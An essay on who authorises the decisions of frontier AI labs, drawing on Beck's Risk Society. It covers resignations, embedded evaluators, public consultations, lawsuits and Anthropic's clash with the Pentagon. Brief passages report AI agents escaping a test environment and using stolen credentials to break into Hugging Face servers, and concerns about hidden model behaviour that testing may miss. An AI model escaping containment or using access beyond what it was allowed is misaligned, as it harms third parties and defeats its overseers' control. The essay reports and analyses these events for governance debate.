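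No vote came first in either case. The government took part in the cryptography disclosure, and federal officials influenced some releases during 2026, but those officials belonged to the executive branch. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump published. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An elected president had endorsed the labs' role without any legislature authorising it.

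It is less clear that debate begins only after use. People had argued about advanced AI for years before these models existed, and the limited release of Mythos Preview left time to debate a general release. But labs use new models internally before they announce them, and outsiders cannot debate a model they don't know about. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly.

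It has also become harder for a legislature to stop the development of more capable models. Stanger notes that one frontier lab has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. Stopping development would now threaten that spending and everyone who depends on it, much as Beck described for industries that had already invested.

The labs fit Beck's account most closely in that one body makes, applies and judges the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the framework, approves releases under it, interprets it and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Outside evaluators working inside the company now add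 scrutiny, but Anthropic still decides what to release.

The state answers for some of the consequences. In December 2026 officials had to calm the public, and agencies had to replace their own systems faster. But the labs did not create the weaknesses, which had always been in the mathematics, and attackers might have found them first. The two companies also moved up their deadline for replacing their own cryptography to the first half of 2027. The case is therefore less one-sided than Beck's account, in which ministers deal with problems that an industry created.

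The labs do not fit the part of Beck's account in which the makers of a technology do not see themselves as changing society. Unlike the first German IVF doctors, Amodei expects his technology to have very wide effects. He writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another and could do great good and great harm.

### A transformation announced in advance

The side effects Beck describes are unintended, but the leaders of frontier labs intend a transformation. They describe it and their reasons publicly, and some ask for laws. Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, so the proposal is more than an attempt to look responsible. It could still help a company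 that already does some of what the law would require.

Much of the change is still a side effect of the labs' decisions. Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risks, and the company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and to research on social impacts. Nobody at a lab decides how an insurance office will divide up its work once a model can handle most claims, or what pupils will stop learning to do for themselves. The labs expect such changes in general, but they don't plan them in detail or take responsibility for them.

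Openness also differs from legitimation. A lab that publishes its reasons gives critics something definite to attack, which Beck's secretive firms did not, but the people affected still have no way to refuse its decisions. A company that asks for a law can also continue as before until a legislature passes one.

Amodei also appeals to the kind of outside constraint that Beck distrusted. He presents the pace of AI development as a choice but calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition with China is a real constraint, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But this leaves Anthropic to decide how much the competition justifies, and the company has a large financial interest in that decision.

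### The lab as a clinic

A frontier lab combines the activities that gave the clinic in Beck's account its power. Its staff do the research, use the results in their own work, offer them to the public and write the rules for all of this. IVF took years to spread from clinic to clinic, but a lab's researchers can use a new model as soon as it is trained, and the lab can change a model's behaviour for all its customers overnight.

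The lab has less power than the clinic in one respect, because it does not represent a profession. The German Medical Association's IVF guidelines covered competing clinics, whereas Anthropic's framework binds only Anthropic, a difficulty the company gave as its reason for version 3.0. Labs do not control the education of future researchers either, although Stanger points out that leading universities increasingly depend on labs for computing power and research credits.

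American officials consulted the companies before telling the public how serious the cryptographic weaknesses were, much as Beck's judges had to consult doctors. But the NSA is better placed than those judges. Soghoian notes that it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, so it can probably check what the labs tell it, whereas most legislatures have no such staff.

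In principle, a lab's decisions are easier to undo than a clinic's. A lab can withdraw a model unless it has published the weights, whereas the birth of a child through IVF cannot be reversed. But by the time a lab wants to withdraw a model, customers may have built their work around it, which makes withdrawal hard in the same way that closing a working IVF programme was.

### Private rule-making or ordinary business?

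The closest application of Beck's term to AI is Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024). He argues that decisions about controlling AI are usually made in "subpolitical" settings such as standards bodies, professional groups of data scientists and academic conferences, including the one where he presented the paper. The people there share methods and standards of evidence, and anyone without the right expertise has little say. They discuss how to make a system fair or accurate, but seldom whether anyone should use AI for a task such as child protection.

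Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses the word somewhat differently from Beck. He criticizes the closed circle of experts, whereas Beck was at least as concerned with the investment that comes before experts meet. In his view, bringing in outside reviewers would improve Anthropic's risk reports but would not make the decisions democratic, because specialists would still be talking to specialists.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two levels of democratic control. The weaker one covers only governments' use of AI. Such use would require published information, specific laws and a supervisor independent of the executive. The stronger one also covers private systems. Citizens' assemblies would decide the general purposes for which people may use AI, and bodies representing those affected would set rules for fields such as elderly care. Members would not choose technical measures, but their decisions would be binding.

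He doubts that the public could often control which systems people build, because building many kinds of AI takes little more than coding skills and a laptop. That was a fair point about the ordinary systems he had in mind, but it does not hold for frontier models, which need enormous computing centres that a government could count about as easily as Germany counted its reactors.

Stanger compares the labs' choices to a constitution. The same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can rewrite the rules for who may use it and on what terms. She has little faith in company-appointed overseers, and cites Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel set up by the company in 2020 to review decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board.

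Stanger does not object to restricting models like Mythos Preview, since she would still put dangerous abilities behind checks on who is asking for them. She wants libraries and other local institutions to run smaller AI systems under rules their communities can change, and she wants users to be able to move their data between providers. These measures would give people an alternative for many everyday purposes, but they would not determine what a frontier lab may train or what it must disclose about a weakness in cryptography that everyone relies on.

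One can argue, against both writers, that these are ordinary product decisions. Every company chooses what to sell and on what conditions, and a customer who dislikes one lab's usage policy can go to another. The labs do make different choices. For example, OpenAI announced a broad release of a model it rated "critical", and within three months Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models. Customers can also download models whose developers have published the weights, and run them under terms that nobody can later change.

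Amodei thinks competition can even raise standards. A company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He says other companies take much more interest in the practice after a few such messages. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he grants that commercial pressure can also lower standards.

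Stanger's claim that the people who live with these systems have "no exit and no voice" is too strong for many customers, such as a business that can send its requests to a different model. It is more accurate for someone who has spent months teaching a model about their work and cannot take that history to a rival.

Competition protects people less well when they are not customers, because someone whose employer, bank or government uses a model cannot cancel the contract. Competition also pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction from the one Amodei describes. The company gave up its unconditional promise in version 3.0 because it feared losing ground to less careful rivals. In December 2026, a customer who switched between Anthropic and OpenAI would have learned nothing more about the cryptographic weaknesses, because both labs had issued the same statement and withheld the same details.

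## Can staff, outside evaluators, courts and the public make the labs answerable?

Beck relies more on courts, the press and dissenting professionals than on parliaments to restrain companies. In the last pages of *Risk Society*, he says that strong, independent courts and media had not been enough. Judges and journalists often cannot recognise a technical danger without an expert's help, so Beck wants the law to protect doctors who openly challenge other doctors and computer scientists who openly challenge other computer scientists. He wants these debates to take place before a risky step and to include people from other fields. He does not say how to organise them, because nobody had tried it.

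He also says little about what should happen if the critics are right and the company carries on regardless. A company can listen to its critics and change nothing. It has more reason to change if they can embarrass it in front of customers, investors or voters. Stopping it requires the power to block a training run or a release even when the company objects.

### Leaving, staying and getting fired

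On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He also gave up money by resigning after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

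Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. The engineer in Beck's proposal would report a danger that outsiders could not have known about, whereas Coxon alleged no particular safety breach and mainly told the public how frightened the people building AI were. Two of his former colleagues confirmed that fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal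 capacity that the more senior employees were more worried.

These statements are credible partly because they were inconvenient for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But they gave outsiders little new information to act on, such as details of a faulty safeguard that an inspector could examine.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's requests for comment, but within days Amodei published a plan for more cautious development. At the end of the month, the heads of the AI companies signed their non-binding pledge with President Trump. The Ukrainian news report *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) treats both as part of the wider debate that Coxon set off.

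In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during testing. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because staff were increasingly concerned. But the companies decided what the pause covered, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

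David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI came closer to what Beck had in mind, because Robinson could describe how the company did its safety work. Robinson had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. According to Сизов, Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more powerful. Robinson wanted labs to operate like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, and thought this required a change of culture as well as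 new rules.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The reply does not answer Robinson's objection that OpenAI learns what is unsafe by releasing it, and it leaves the company to decide when to slow down. The journalist Jasper Jackson had already written in the newsletter *Transformer* in September that scrapping OpenAI's Astra 6.1 model looked right but that OpenAI should not be the one to decide.

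On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the two sides' accounts, which are hard to reconcile. OpenAI said it had not fired the three for speaking out, and that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a security incident, and Korbak considered talking to METR part of his job. The researchers also wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

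OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A lab does need to keep some secrets, since details of its safeguards could help an attacker. Yet the case shows that a right to criticise is of little use if it covers only opinions. Hubinger and Marks could say publicly that AI might kill everyone, but an employee who wants to show why usually needs test results or documents that belong to the company.

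In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* California has required some protection for whistleblowers at frontier labs since January 2026. Even so, the three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

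### Should critics stay?

A day before OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, published an appeal to researchers at the labs. Bengio (2026) accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He asks those who put safety first to leave and work elsewhere, such as at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He was therefore also recruiting for LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

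If the most worried people leave, the labs lose the employees most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, taking their criticism with them. Beck's remedy depends on these critics staying. Without them, outsiders would also find a lab harder to understand, because its remaining staff would see less reason to raise an alarm.

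Coxon's account of his colleagues weakens this argument. He described people who were nearly resigned to the race going on whatever they did, and who put their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Critics who stay but stop objecting do little to restrain a company. Leaving also has a different effect when many people do it together. Beck compared the right to criticise with the right to strike, and a strike works because the employer needs the labour. Frontier research depends on scarce skills, so a large group that walked out, or threatened to, might delay a model. A few separate resignations can embarrass a lab, but the lab can replace those people and carry on.

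### Evaluators inside the labs

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that voters will not demand limits on AI while only the companies can see what their best systems do. He writes that a lab could lose control of its models without the public ever knowing. He wants the companies to disclose more about the pace of progress, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum standards in their safety frameworks and let independent assessors check that they do.

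METR had just shown what such an assessor can contribute. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August, so people outside OpenAI no longer had to rely only on the company's account. Benton could cite METR's findings when he explained his departure.

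In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees now had access much like that of its own staff. METR writes its own reports, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Five weeks earlier, the three dismissed researchers had written a letter urging the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. OpenAI did at least some of what they asked, though it is unclear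 what part the letter played.

These rights are substantial, because an evaluator that can publish without the company's approval can embarrass it, and a company that expects this has a reason to fix problems first. But delay weakens them more in AI than in most industries, because labs replace their models within months and a late report may describe one that customers have already stopped using. An agreed scope also lets the company help decide which questions the evaluators ask.

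Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners work for a public agency, enter under a statute and report to officials who can order the bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation, and its staff can report that they consider a model dangerous but cannot prevent its release.

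Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. If Korbak is right about why he lost his job, his former colleagues will now hesitate to speak freely to METR, however generous its formal access. If OpenAI is right, the company only needs to give staff clear rules about what they may share. Evaluators may also grow too close to the companies they examine. Benton's manager at Anthropic was Hubinger, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This closeness is hard to avoid because few people outside the labs have the necessary skills. The same dependence on insiders led Beck to seek protection for them.

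### Asking a thousand people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, recruited about 1,000 American adults for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The sample roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements with support across different groups of voters, merged duplicates and reworded the resulting list as principles for training a model.

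About half of the ideas in the public's document matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one model on each document. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. This result is useful because a company might have cited a loss of capability as a reason not to use public input.

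The public's answers did not bind Anthropic. It later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But it treated the public's document as a whole as research and remained free to rewrite the constitution.

OpenAI ran a larger programme called collective alignment. It began by paying outside teams to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. It found that they mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. It rejected other changes. One would have permitted more political content tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI had a good reason to reject it, because such content could be used to manipulate voters on a large scale. But OpenAI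 was free to reject any change, whatever its reasons, so the consultation was only advisory.

Both labs asked how models should behave, but not whether to train more capable ones, how quickly, or how much danger to accept. Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, two Australian legal scholars, see this as a general weakness of consultations that companies run themselves. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), they point out that a company can leave out the subjects most likely to disrupt its business. It also judges which recommendations are feasible. Even with a good sample, a majority vote can also miss a practice that badly harms a small group, because few people outside that group may worry about it. Discussion can help participants understand such cases, but only if somebody from the group takes part. Nobody can list in advance all the groups a general model will affect,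 because its uses keep changing.

### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

A judge can order a company to stop, which no employee or evaluator can do. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, an insurance trade publication, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Now that these warnings are being used as evidence against the labs, their lawyers might advise them to be less open about the dangers.

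The plaintiffs have a harder task than the neighbours who stopped Hoechst's insulin plant in 1989. Hoechst needed official permission to operate, so judges could consider whether any statute allowed the authorities to grant it. An American lab needs no licence to train a model, so there is none for a judge to cancel. The nonprofits must show that a general business law covers a catastrophe that has not happened. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition statute must also show that they themselves lost money or property.

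A judge may well say that such a large question belongs to the legislature. The court in Hesse said much the same about genetic engineering, but its ruling kept the plant closed until the Bundestag acted. If the California court declines to intervene, the labs can continue until the legislature acts. The suit could still embarrass them if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, and the public might learn more from those than from a resignation letter.

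Eight weeks earlier, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers had made almost the opposite complaint in court. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law normally protects customers from rivals that agree to hold back a product. A week before the suit, Benton had written that companies would need legal protection to restrain themselves together. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

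The subscribers would have to prove an agreement. Executives who separately tell the public that AI should slow down have not necessarily made one. If they did agree, a good motive might not protect them legally. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The problem therefore affects any lab that would slow down only if its rivals did too, which was Anthropic's position when it rewrote its safety framework. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

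Beck hoped that independent courts would strengthen the critics of technology. But anyone with a legal claim can go to court, including customers who want AI sooner and the labs themselves, as when Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A court that restrained the labs in one case could make it riskier for them to hold back voluntarily in another.

### Who authorised them?

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, hold that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say on equal terms, directly or through others. They would not call a lab's rules democratic if the lab kept control, even if it did everything else its critics ask, publishing its reasons, welcoming evaluators and consulting a perfect sample of the public. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they say that most debate about AI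 rules concerns whether the results would be good, which overlooks who chose the goals.

They distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy". A democratic agent makes rules on behalf of others because those people have authorised it, either directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. An agent of democracy strengthens values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion without that authorisation. An AI company can be an agent of democracy if its commitments are more than a way to win customers' trust. But behaving well would not make it a democratic agent, because even if it passed on citizens' concerns accurately, nobody would have authorised it to speak for them.

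Companies have influence because they know more about AI than most officials do, which Erman and Furendal call epistemic authority, and because their money and products give them market authority. Campaign groups may have moral authority because people accept that their cause is good. None of these is democratic authorisation, but a public body can grant it. For example, governments gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply the laws of war. Erman and Furendal think groups with moral authority, and possibly those with expertise, could receive a similar role in AI, but they consider this unlikely for companies.

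This argument also depends on labs' decisions counting as governance, so it faces the objection that they are ordinary product decisions. Erman and Furendal's definition of governance includes companies' internal ethics guidelines and is broad enough to cover almost any corporate policy. Their case is strongest where a lab's decision binds people who are not its customers, as in the choice of who would learn about the weaknesses in internet cryptography. It is weaker for decisions about the tone of a chatbot that users can easily replace.

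Cohen and Suzor focus on contestability, meaning whether people can challenge how a company uses its authority, more than on where that authority comes from. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and they learn more as a technology spreads, so no consultation can settle the question for good. A company that expects serious challenges has a reason to keep listening after a consultation ends, and those challenges can come from people it did not think to invite.

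According to Cohen and Suzor, this works only under three conditions. People must be able to organise, because a single user has neither the time nor the expertise to take on a lab. The power to make rules must be separate from the power to enforce and judge them. Critics need information that does not come from the company. The labs meet these conditions unevenly. Their employees are well organised, as the 1,300 signatures show, but patients, pupils and office workers have no comparable group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust separates some power inside the company, but outsiders cannot appeal to it. Information has improved most, thanks to METR. Nolan notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, they will also have to describe their risks in documents for investors, possibly including the risk of human extinction.

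Mythen's criticism of Beck applies here too, since people with money and education would make the most use of new ways to object. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge the cost of participation and suggest that companies may have to help pay it, although a group that depends on a lab's money may hesitate to criticize the lab. They also accept that not every decision should be open to the same challenge. A detailed public debate about the cryptographic weaknesses would have alerted attackers, but a court or an independent panel sworn to secrecy could have reviewed the decision to withhold them.

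An evaluator could have a similar role if a legislature gave it one. METR already has the expertise and the access. Under a statutory mandate, the lab could no longer withdraw its invitation, and the legislature could decide whether a damaging report should delay a release.

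## Who decides when a lab's terms conflict with the US government's demands?

Congress has not given METR, or anyone else, the power to delay the release of an AI model. In 2026 the US executive branch took some decisions away from the labs without waiting for Congress. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its models and punished the company when it refused. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from its customers.

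### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the military dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version obtained through Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help build AI into the Pentagon's work.

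Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. In Lessig's terms, the limits worked as law rather than code, because the Pentagon could break them and Anthropic could only complain afterwards, if it found out.

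In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

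Amodei spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

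The first reason is a warning any careful manufacturer might give, since a company usually knows better than its customers what its product cannot do. The second is a political judgement about how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic may well be right that the law has fallen behind, but building the model gives it no special authority to set the missing rules.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

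Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

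The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as too dangerous for the military to use and the other treated it as too important for the military to lose. The second threat also went beyond what Lindblom thought a government could normally do, since he held that officials can forbid a company to act but cannot order it to invest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to prioritise defence orders. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, so no court decided whether the government can use it to force a company to sell software on terms the company has rejected.

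Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces.

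On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision, Michael finished the four-page risk memorandum justifying it. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael also sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's order. The Treasury ended its use of Anthropic's products, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with the company. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

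In the memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that the company was conducting the dispute in the press and that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an AI news site's account of the later appeal ruling, cites as background media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

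Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. Still, the incident explains the Pentagon's alarm better than the complaints about the press do, because officers planning a raid do not want to wonder whether a supplier will approve. Michael also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but to the Pentagon it looked like the company was claiming the right to approve operations. None of this is much evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

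### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the contract addressed both by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. It would also run the models on cloud servers with its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence to the contract that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI's announcement, with less public discussion of limits.

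In an internal message that reached the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". His verdict needs some caution because he was writing about a rival on the day it took over some of his company's business. Still, OpenAI took the limits in its contract from existing government rules, whereas Anthropic wrote its own and wanted them to apply even to lawful uses.

OpenAI may nevertheless have kept more practical control than Anthropic. If its safety software works as the company described, OpenAI can detect and refuse particular requests, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI and rejected Anthropic, which had only a contract clause. This makes more sense if officials objected mainly to a company's claim that it could forbid a lawful use.

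### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief are separate authorities. They are section 3252, a military purchasing rule that Congress enacted in 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

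| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the section 3252 designation and the wider bans |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

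In March Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin (2026) specified in her order that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's judges were more cautious. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and left the designation in force.

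Lin's August ruling rests mainly on freedom of speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements substantially motivated the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's rhetoric and ideology, and in Michael's memorandum, which tied the growing risk to Anthropic's statements in the press. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

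The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. But its lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever contract it signed. Lin pointed out that, on this argument, signing would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal alone could not explain it.

She also held that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. Congress wrote the section for an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. The government had dropped its main accusation, that Anthropic had secret access to models already running on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also found that the government had acted without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and that no law let Hegseth forbid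 contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

The government's better argument, which its lawyers made at a hearing in July, was that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a hidden change. The worry is reasonable, because researchers cannot yet rule out every hidden behaviour by testing, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

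### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law more broadly. In their view, it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, whatever its motive.

Anthropic told the court that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

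On speech, the two judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulation of AI. They also excused the lack of advance notice, because an earlier hearing would probably have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had declined to change his mind on 3 June.

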